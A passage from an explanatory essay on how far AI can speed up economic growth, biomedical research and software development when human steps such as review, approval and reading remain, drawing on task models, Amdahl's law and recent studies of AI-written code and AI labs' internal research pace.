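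The infinite income follows from the equations and is not a forecast. The two cases have the same σ, so they show how much depends on how fast machines improve. In the slower case, whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually take over all of them makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about Jones's essay, treats his arguments as strong reasons to expect little extra growth from AI for at least a decade or two. This forecast fits the slower case much better than the faster one. Jones and Tonetti describe the two cases as extremes and expect something in between.

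### Is the projected growth too slow?

Large parts of an economy can change radically even if overall growth stays slow. In Jones and Tonetti's own data, total factor productivity in making computers and electronics grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, a more than 45-fold increase. The average for private business as a whole since 1950 was 1.2% a year. A GDP forecast is therefore little help in predicting how quickly AI could transform a field such as software or drug design.

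*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) accepts the model for studying past growth but doubts that it captures what is new about AI. In the model, a new idea raises productivity across all tasks at once, but real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever task is holding them back. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI that speeds up AI research can't create a faster feedback loop of its own. It also leaves out "digital workers", which a company could add much faster than the human workforce grows.

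Coey's changes would mostly make the weak links disappear sooner, without altering how much they hold back growth in the meantime. Coey also suggests that AI might help people do the bottleneck tasks faster, which would directly reduce how much those tasks hold back growth. Jones and Tonetti instead have people and machines replace each other within a task. They assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection. If some tasks always need people, long-run growth falls to this rate, so AI that made people improve by 2% a year would quadruple long-run growth. Coey hasn't built a model with any of these changes.

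In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, Peter McCluskey argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. He discusses a later version of the projections, in which σ is 0.2 and the faster case reaches 13% growth by 2040. He expects at least 30%, mainly because he thinks robots will match a typical person at general labour around the end of this decade. Other constraints, such as energy, would then limit growth.

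In the task model, he is right that human labour stops limiting output once machines can do everything. But his growth forecast doesn't require machines to do everything. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output by about 14. If machines took over 93% of people's current tasks and everything else was plentiful, people could do about 14 times as much of each remaining task. Output could then grow that much even with σ at 0. His forecast depends much more on robots arriving on time. His main evidence is METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, a trend he expects to hold for physical work too.

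McCluskey and Jones also disagree about which tasks are essential. Jones and Tonetti list some that people may keep doing for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. In their model, every task is essential because σ is below one. McCluskey thinks that by about 2030 machines will be better than people at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, and that any tasks left to people, perhaps including dementia care, won't be.

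## Which steps have to wait for people, and why?

A nurse might sit with a patient with dementia because no machine can do the job, because the hospital's rules call for a nurse, or because the patient wants a person there. Better robots would solve only the lack of a capable machine. How long a human step goes on delaying a project therefore depends on why a person does it. There are four main reasons:

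- AI can't do the step yet. A robot might be unable to take blood from a frightened child, for example.
- A rule or an organisation reserves the step for a person. A school might let only teachers decide final grades, even if software would give the same ones.
- Someone has to check the result. An engineer might read AI-written code before customers use it because nobody knows how often the AI makes mistakes.
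- The person is the other party. Patients consent to operations, voters choose governments and customers decide what to buy. Even if an AI could predict their answers perfectly, its prediction wouldn't be their consent, vote or purchase.

One way to tell these reasons apart is to imagine an AI that does the step perfectly. If people would then hand the step over, the obstacle was the AI's ability. If they would hesitate because they couldn't tell its work was perfect, the obstacle is the need to check it. If they could tell but weren't allowed to use it, the obstacle is a rule. If the answer would be worthless unless it came from a particular person, the step has to wait for that person because they are the other party.

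A step can need people for several of these reasons at once. An ethics committee has to approve a medical trial because the rules require it, and the committee also checks the researchers' plans. Better AI alone would not remove this step, because somebody would have to change the rules, and they would probably want good evidence that the AI's checks were reliable.

### Delays that aren't human

Cells take days to grow, and concrete takes time to harden. A trial that measures a drug's effect after three months lasts at least three months. Taking people out of the process wouldn't shorten these delays, so they don't belong in the human share, but they still limit how much the whole project can speed up. Suppose a 100-day project includes 10 days of approvals followed by 10 days of growing cells. If everything else took no time, the project would take 20 days, which is 5 times as fast. Removing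 the approvals too would raise the limit only to 10 times.

A drug trial may have to wait for a patient to decide whether to take part, which is a human step, and then for her body to respond to the drug, which is not.

It can be hard to tell how much of a delay people cause. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the slowness of clinical trials, but he thinks much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work, since only a very large study can detect a small benefit. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he suggests about two would have been enough. If he is right, the other seven were avoidable, but someone who thinks the longer observation was medically necessary would attribute some of that time to biology.

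### Working time and waiting time

A human step consists of *working time*, when somebody is doing it, and *waiting time*, when the file sits in a queue or a committee looks for a date to meet. Waiting time can be far longer. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* cites one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, and another in which reviewers spent about six hours on each review per round, which is about 0.2% of 17 weeks.

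Suppose a 100-day project has one human step, an approval that takes ten days but involves only one hour of reading. That step limits the project's speedup to a factor of 10. If the approver read the file as soon as it arrived, the approval would take only one of the project's original 2,400 hours, and the limit would rise to a factor of 2,400.

| Length of the approval | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | Speedup if AI is 1,000 times as fast | Ceiling |
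|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| One day | 10 | 92 | 100 |
| One hour | 11 | 759 | 2,400 |

The approver does the same work in every row. Reading twice as fast would save half an hour, which would make almost no difference when the queue lasts ten days. Without the queue, saving that half hour would double the maximum speedup.

Getting rid of a queue may be easy for one urgent project but hard for all projects at once. An approver who spends an hour on each file and has 30 hours a week for the job can handle 30 files a week. If AI helps applicants send in 40 a week, the backlog grows by ten files a week. After a year, 520 files are waiting, and a new one waits more than 17 weeks. Faster AI can therefore make a human step take longer, even if the work in it stays the same, as seems to have happened with code review.

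Some waiting is also deliberate. A cooling-off period gives a buyer time to reconsider, and a public consultation stays open for weeks so that people can hear about it and respond. Even an organisation with no backlog would have to wait for these to end.

### How fast people read, speak and think

Even without the queue, people need time to take in information, think about it and answer. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. At the average rate, the approver can read about 14,000 words in the hour.

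People can't read much faster than this and still understand the text. The eyes move along a line in short jumps and take in letters only when they stop. Brysbaert quotes a rough estimate that they stop four times a second and take in about seven letters each time, which comes to 280 words a minute. He also cites a review that found people can't read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

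Checking a text can be slower than reading it. Brysbaert describes old reading tests in which students had to mark a word that didn't fit in each paragraph. They read about 309 words a minute on very easy texts, but on harder texts they read 212 in one test and between 130 and 154 in another. At 150 words a minute, the approver's 14,000 words would take more than an hour and a half. Checking a calculation or code could take much longer, because the checker may have to work it out again.

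The speed of speech limits meetings and phone calls. Brysbaert puts reading aloud at 183 words a minute. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues measured speech in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), by the French research organisation CNRS. Some languages pack more information into each syllable, but their speakers produce fewer syllables per second, so all the languages came out at roughly 39 bits a second.

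Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that deliberate human activity of almost any kind runs at about 10 bits a second. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist at about 10 bits a second. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded have to memorise it first, and one record-holder did this in about 5.5 seconds. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits, which works out to 12 bits a second. By comparison, the senses gather about a billion bits a second.

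Zheng and Meister's method gives a rate of only 13 bits a second for speech at 160 words a minute, compared with Coupé and colleagues' 39. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team measured predictability. Coupé and colleagues measured how well each syllable predicts the next, while Zheng and Meister's figure of one bit per character also accounts for clues from earlier in the text.

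The limit of 10 bits a second is also disputed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. The objection could matter for a surgeon's hand movements, but less for approvals, checks and negotiations.

Faster connections between brains and computers might not help much either. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits include only information that changes the outcome of a task. Hitting a key harder adds none, because the same letter appears. Zheng and Meister half-jokingly suggest that typing through a brain implant with very many channels may be about as fast as making a phone call.

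The time a decision takes depends on how much the person has to read to choose well, so none of these rates sets a minimum. A yes or no is only one bit, which would take a tenth of a second at 10 bits a second. Reading time could become a problem if AI produces much more text. Amodei expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times the typist's speed, an AI would write 12,000 words a minute, and a person would need 50 minutes to read each minute's output.

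The AI could write a 1,000-word summary, which takes about four minutes to read. That may be enough for a director who only needs to choose between two plans. But a person whose job is to find the AI's mistakes can't rely on the AI to decide what to leave out.

### Estimates for biomedical research

Biomedical research combines all four kinds of human step with long biological delays. To estimate how much AI could speed it up, the team behind *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* divided a project into nine tasks:

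1. reviewing what researchers already know
2. forming a hypothesis
3. designing the experiment
4. getting ethics approval and permits
5. carrying out the experiment
6. analysing the data
7. interpreting the results
8. writing the paper
9. publishing it

They treated carrying out the experiment as physical work and the other eight tasks as cognitive work. They estimated that "next-level" AI, which automates part of the process but needs a lot of human help, would double the speed of both kinds of work. For "maximum-level" AI, which does expert research with little or no supervision, they estimated maximum speedups of 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones.

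These factors came from a search of the literature up to March 2025, which found 20 reported speedups in 16 publications. Most were either below 3 times or far higher, and the team based the maximum level on the high group. In one case, the AI system PaperQA2 wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes each. Human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours, so the AI was about 75 to 300 times as fast. In another, a robot chemist carried out 688 experiments in 8 days. Doing them by hand, at half a day each, would have taken about 40 times as long.

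The high figures mostly describe single tasks under favourable conditions. The robot's speedup is also a gain in throughput, since it handled 16 samples in parallel, so a chemist who needs the result of one experiment before planning the next would gain less. One example that covers a longer stretch of research is a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. Its developer reported going from discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months instead of at least five or six years, a speedup of three to four times.

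The team applied its factors to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, three of which were biological time that nothing could shorten. Next-level AI cut the project to 19.5 months, and maximum-level AI cut it to 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup. The three biological months made up 83% of those 3.6 months.

In this calculation, ethics approval and publication also become 100 times as fast, even though people still have to sign them off. The team reports that ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. Suppose approval still took 50 days, peer review still took 17 weeks, and the project had to wait for both. With maximum-level AI, the project would take about nine months and go only four times as fast. If only the working time remained, the project would again go almost ten times as fast.

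The team also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led and published in leading journals. Those projects took 72 months on average, with 73% of the time spent on cognitive tasks. Almost all of them thought the maximum speedup factors were too high for designing experiments (7 out of 7 who answered), carrying them out (7 out of 8) and forming hypotheses (7 out of 8). They were more open to large speedups in ethics approval (4 out of 7 thought these plausible), writing papers (4 out of 8) and publication (3 out of 8).

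The researchers expected a larger speedup in ethics approval and publication than in the science itself. This is plausible even though people make the decisions, because much of that time seems to be spent waiting. A hundredth of 17 weeks is about 29 hours, which is enough for a six-hour review if the reviewer starts at once. But one researcher wrote that the speed of peer review and of co-authors' replies "cannot be changed". All eight thought that the time the scientific community needs to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

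Eight people are too few to represent a whole field, and they saw the published speedups before they answered, which could have influenced them. They were also estimating the effects of an AI that none of them had used.

### Amodei's list of limits

Amodei also arrived at a tenfold speedup for biology, but by a different route. In the essay he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asks what would still hold them back. Amodei lists five factors:

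- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware have their own pace, and so does communication with people.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments are slow to change.
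- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

Only two of the five factors in Amodei's essay involve people, and the essay doesn't separate the reasons a person might be needed. A law that requires a clinical trial and a patient who refuses to join one would both count as human constraints. Amodei expects the factors to matter less over time, as AI finds ways around many of them. For example, AI might develop laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments.

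Amodei's estimate rests on a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, which he thinks drive more than half of progress in biology. The gene-editing tool CRISPR is one example. He argues that a lack of skilled researchers limits these discoveries more than slow experiments do. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, for instance, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

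He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. Both would be at least 100 times the normal rate. The length of the period matters because experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat some of them in sequence, learning from each result. AI could raise throughput by running many such sequences in parallel, but a single year may be too short to complete even one.

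Liang explained the same forecast by pointing to a chain of insights that have to come one after another. Amodei's own reason is that experiments and hardware take time. He assumes AI does or directs nearly everything biologists do, so his estimate is not evidence that human thinking limits biology to a tenfold speedup.

The agreement between Amodei and the biomedical team is also weaker than it looks. Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI, is guessing how fast a whole field could advance, while the team calculated how long one project would take. The team's tenfold figure depends heavily on the three months it allowed for biology. With six months, the project would go only 5.6 times as fast, and with one month, about 21 times as fast. The team also assumed that researchers would keep doing the same kinds of experiment, so it didn't account for simulations that might replace some of them.

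## What happens to total output where AI already does much of the work?

Software is the best place to see how much total output rises when AI speeds up one step of a process. By 2026, AI wrote most of the code at some software companies, and developers keep a dated record of almost every change they make. These companies therefore have to guess less than the biomedical researchers, who had never used the AI whose effects they were estimating.

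Developers save their work in *commits*, which are small sets of changes to the code. When the changes are ready, the developer opens a *pull request*, a request for colleagues to review the code and merge it into the shared version. From time to time the team packages the merged code as a *release*, a numbered version that people can install. AI can write a commit in minutes, but people have traditionally reviewed pull requests and decided what to release.

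### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

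By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. In their main estimate, AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 by April 2026. Only about 12% came as soon as a developer adopted the tools, and the rest built up over months of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because the average over the whole period ranges from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and because developers chose when to start.

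The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than total pull requests, so developers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues could not measure how much the additional code was worth to the company or its customers.

The company also had more developers by the end, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, which left each reviewer with about twice as many. Review changed a great deal as a result:

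| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| a review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the growth in pull requests gives a rough idea of how much reviewing people did. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

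If the company had required people to keep commenting on 39% of pull requests, and reviewers had written no more comments than they did, the total could have risen only about 1.7 times instead of 3.1 times. Slow human review would have held back the company's output much as the argument predicts. It didn't, because human review turned out to be customary rather than necessary. The company stopped requiring it for many changes and let AI review them instead.

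It is hard to tell whether this lowered the quality of the company's code. Developers withdrew no larger a share of merged changes than before, and AI-written changes didn't lead to an unusual number of follow-up fixes. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Both measures would miss a security hole nobody has found yet, or code that becomes expensive to maintain in three years.

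### More changes, but not faster ones

The company's throughput rose, but its latency didn't fall. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, allowing for their size. Since the target was set in June 2025, the AI-written ones had taken about 22% longer from first commit to completion:

- Developers opened them about 3% sooner after the first commit.
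- They waited about 15% longer for a person to look at them.
- They then took about 20% longer to get through review.

The figures leave out any time AI saved before the first commit, which could be much of the total saving. They are also correlations, and developers might give AI the changes that are harder to review in ways that size doesn't capture.

The company's slowest changes show a similar pattern. Before the surge in AI use, nine tenths of the pull requests that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. The time needed to finish nine tenths of them peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, delays peaked in 2025 and then shrank, but only because more pull requests received no written human comment. Developers whose changes needed a thorough human review were still waiting longer than before AI, while the company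 produced three times as much code.

He and his colleagues consider this an unusually favourable case because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and many of its projects were new. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller effect could be due to chance. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one AI tool grew from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

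Human review is also patchy in open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little previous stake in a project got AI-assisted changes approved faster than its core members did.

But the missing reviews may have a cause other than AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those without traceable AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that much of it comes from a few very active people whose work gets little review. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on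 every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI.

### From code to finished software

A merged pull request is still only part of a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains further along the process. They combined public records from GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code, with Microsoft's internal data on who was using AI tools. Their sample covers more than 100,000 developers and three kinds of tool:

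- *Autocomplete* suggests code as the developer types.
- Agents that run alongside the developer write and edit code while the developer watches.
- Autonomous agents take on a whole task and come back with a finished pull request.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared how the output of the two changed. Someone about to start a big project might both adopt a new tool and write more code, so the researchers also ran the same test on coding tools without AI to check that the method didn't produce gains by itself.

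The effect shrank with each step towards a finished product. The first two columns of the table give the paper's estimates for developers who adopted all three kinds of tool. The other two show what each estimate would imply under Amdahl's formula if releases were the whole process.

| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level | Implied share of the process that got faster | Implied ceiling |
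|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 24% | 1.32 |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 31% | 1.45 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 36% | 1.56 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 38% | 1.63 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 69% | 3.25 |
| Releases | 1.3 | – | – |

The calculation for commits uses s = 2.8 and S = 1.3. Solving 1.3 = 1/((1 − p) + p/2.8) for p gives about 0.36. If 36% of the process became 2.8 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, releases would rise by 30%. Even if that 36% took no time at all, releases would rise by at most 56%.

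This is only an illustration, because the data are counts of finished items and Amdahl's formula uses elapsed times. If a team that publishes monthly releases finished its features in a third of the time and put three times as many into each release, its number of releases wouldn't change, and applying the formula to that number would show no speedup. The number of releases can also rise without any project finishing sooner, if developers run more projects at once.

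The implied ceiling also depends heavily on which measure is used for the part that AI speeds up, ranging from 1.32 to 3.25. Nothing in the data supports choosing commits over lines of code or pull requests.

Demirer and colleagues instead used a version of the economists' task model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for tasks across the economy, and it is based on data about AI rather than older machines. A much simplified version of the model, with a single stage and a fixed amount of human effort, gives a ceiling of about 1.33 when applied to the same figures on commits and releases. If that is right, these developers were already close to the most that faster coding could give them.

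The estimate of 0.25 relies on the assumption that human effort limited releases. If many developers had no reason to publish more often, their lack of interest would appear in the model as a shortage of human effort, and the true elasticity would be higher.

Changes in release counts can also have causes that predate AI. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that software packages created after ChatGPT's launch averaged 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for packages from 2014. But the average had already reached 10 by 2019, well before modern AI coding tools.

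An earlier estimate suggests an even weaker link between AI-written code and output. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise AI-written functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) in over 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but increased code contributions by only 3.6%. If developers did nothing but write functions, and AI wrote 29% of them instantly, output would have risen by about 41%. Developers evidently spent much of their time on other things, or saved little time on the functions AI wrote.

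### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have better tools than most firms and a strong reason to use them on their own work. They also choose which figures to publish, and those figures may help them attract customers and investors.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI system, wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. Some of the extra code was for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have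 taken a person four years.

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, and it cites Amdahl's law to explain why. It responded much as the company in He and colleagues' study did. Claude now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. When Anthropic applied this check to past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its public website.

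Anthropic's checks at the time had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement. But the test included only mistakes that people had missed, so it doesn't measure how many of the mistakes people do catch would get past Claude. Anthropic would need to know that before it stopped human review altogether.

Like code review, choosing what to work on is a bottleneck at Anthropic. Staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, and Anthropic thinks people are still better than Claude at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

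OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, its researchers' agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This measures running time rather than work done, since an agent that runs for eight hours might do what a person does in an hour or in a week. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than such figures.

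Over the previous six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human 4 to 8 hours. How much this slows the work depends mainly on how long the agents wait for help, which OpenAI doesn't report.

Use of the agents grew much faster than this kind of human help could have. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal over the same period, so agents can't be the only cause of the increase in experiments.

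None of these figures shows whether research moved faster. An experiment might confirm what everyone already suspected, and a researcher might run twice as many experiments because she now learns half as much from each one.

### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete, tried to answer that question for Anthropic. It published its report on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. The main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's models had improved about as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace.

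The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR is less certain than that interval implies, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

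Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company put the speedup at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds its own successors.) According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the figure was 1.7 when Anthropic released a later model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released, so an estimate based only on public models would have missed some of the change.

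The finding surprised many people, including METR's own team. Benjamin Todd had judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress very much.

This is much better evidence about speed than a count of pull requests. It compares how long the same amount of progress took at two times, which is close to what S means in Amdahl's law. But it assumes that one point on the index is the same amount of progress at every level. METR also points out that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in less tidy work. METR adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

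METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the speedup. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current speedup to the use of AI, but considers that number very uncertain. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One possible cause is the switch to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that scores have risen about two to three times as fast for these models as for others. But companies already had reasoning models well before October 2025, so the switch can explain only part of a speedup that began after that date.

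In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, a much larger number than METR's. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered without much effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster to the same degree. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

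Amdahl's formula shows how both numbers could be true. If individual work became 12 times as fast and Anthropic as a whole became twice as fast, individual work made up about 55% of the original time. Speeding up that work further could then never make the company more than 2.2 times as fast as it was originally, so Anthropic would have little more to gain from making its researchers faster. But if they are only three times as fast, the same overall speedup means individual work made up 75% of the original time, and the limit is 4 times. Without knowing how much time AI saves each person, nobody can tell from the overall pace how close the company is to its limit.

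Part of the remaining time is spent waiting for models to train and experiments to run, which would take just as long if no people were involved.

METR found no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would become a serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, which changed several times as METR received more data. Those possible obstacles also don't include the human steps that Anthropic had called a bottleneck in June, such as reviewing code and choosing what to work on. METR was told that most of the speedup comes from AI that assists researchers, not from AI that works alone, so people were still involved in most of the work.

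Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research. METR's finding is more independent than Anthropic's own figures, but it rests on data that Anthropic supplied and the public can't see.

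### Other reasons why output might lag behind

Slow human steps could explain why releases rose by 30% while commits rose by 180%, or why Anthropic's models improve twice as fast when its engineers merge 8 times as much code. But at least three other explanations are possible, and they lead to different expectations about what happens next.

**Computing power may be scarce.** An AI researcher with a hundred ideas can test only as many as the company's chips allow. OpenAI calls computing power a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its newest model, Astra, for security reasons. In the training work analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of what this freed. This suggests strong demand among OpenAI's researchers, since people with plenty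 of chips would have had less reason to find new uses for them so quickly.

This explanation fits ordinary software firms much less well. The company in He and colleagues' study set no budget for AI use, and its delays built up in human review. The explanation could matter a great deal for AI laboratories, where removing people from the process would then help less than expected because experiments would still have to wait for chips.

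**The extra output may not be worth much.** Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's and Chrome's stores but hardly at all on the download site SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

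Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are bad or people need time to discover and adopt good ones. If the apps are bad, faster human review wouldn't make them more useful. If people haven't found them yet, human attention is again the limit, but now it is the attention of customers, whose decisions a software company can't hand over to AI.

The company that tried to double its output is a partial counterexample, because its developers produced more features and bug fixes, not just more routine maintenance. But even there, nobody measured whether customers noticed.

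**Organisations may need time to adapt.** He and colleagues compare AI to the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work and trained their staff. In their own data, the gain took nine months of use to reach about twofold. A similar delay may affect AI laboratories. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers in the top tenth of users spend more than ten times as much on agents as the median researcher, which suggests that most researchers there haven't yet worked out how to use many agents at once.

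If slow adaptation is the main problem, releases should start to catch up with code as teams get used to the tools. Demirer and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this. With autocomplete alone, the oldest of the three kinds of tool, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%. By Amdahl's formula, that means 34% of the process got faster, compared with 36% for all three kinds of tool together. Measured in commits, then, the newer tools made coding much faster but sped up about the same share of the process. But measured in lines of code, the share rose from 13% to 24%, as it would if AI had begun to help with more than typing. Neither result can separate the effect of better tools from that of better-organised teams, and most developers had used autonomous agents for only a short time.

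## Can many AI copies working at once get around the cap?

The speedup ceiling limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many can run at once. An AI system is software, so anyone with enough chips can start a thousand *parallel instances* of it, and each copy can work with different people.

Suppose a thousand AI copies each run a venture like the 100-day project, with 20 days of steps that people must do. Even if the AI's own work took no time, each venture would still take 20 days. But the copies would finish a thousand ventures every 20 days, so by day 100, when an ordinary company would be finishing its first, they would have finished 5,000. Whoever controlled the copies would get far more done in total, even though no single venture went faster than the cap allows.

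Much of that difference comes from the number of people involved. Suppose one person used to do all 100 days of work in a venture, and AI now does 80 of them. A thousand people could finish 1,000 ventures in 100 days without AI and up to 5,000 with it. AI multiplies their output by up to five, which matches the speedup ceiling, and the rest of the gain comes from having a thousand people.

Extra copies help more when the human steps are mostly waiting. If the 20 days contain only four hours of work, one person with an eight-hour day could serve 40 ventures at once. The people might also be easy to find. The copies would plan each venture, write its software and draft its contracts, and many more people can sign a form or try out a product than can do that work.

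### A fixed time instead of a fixed job

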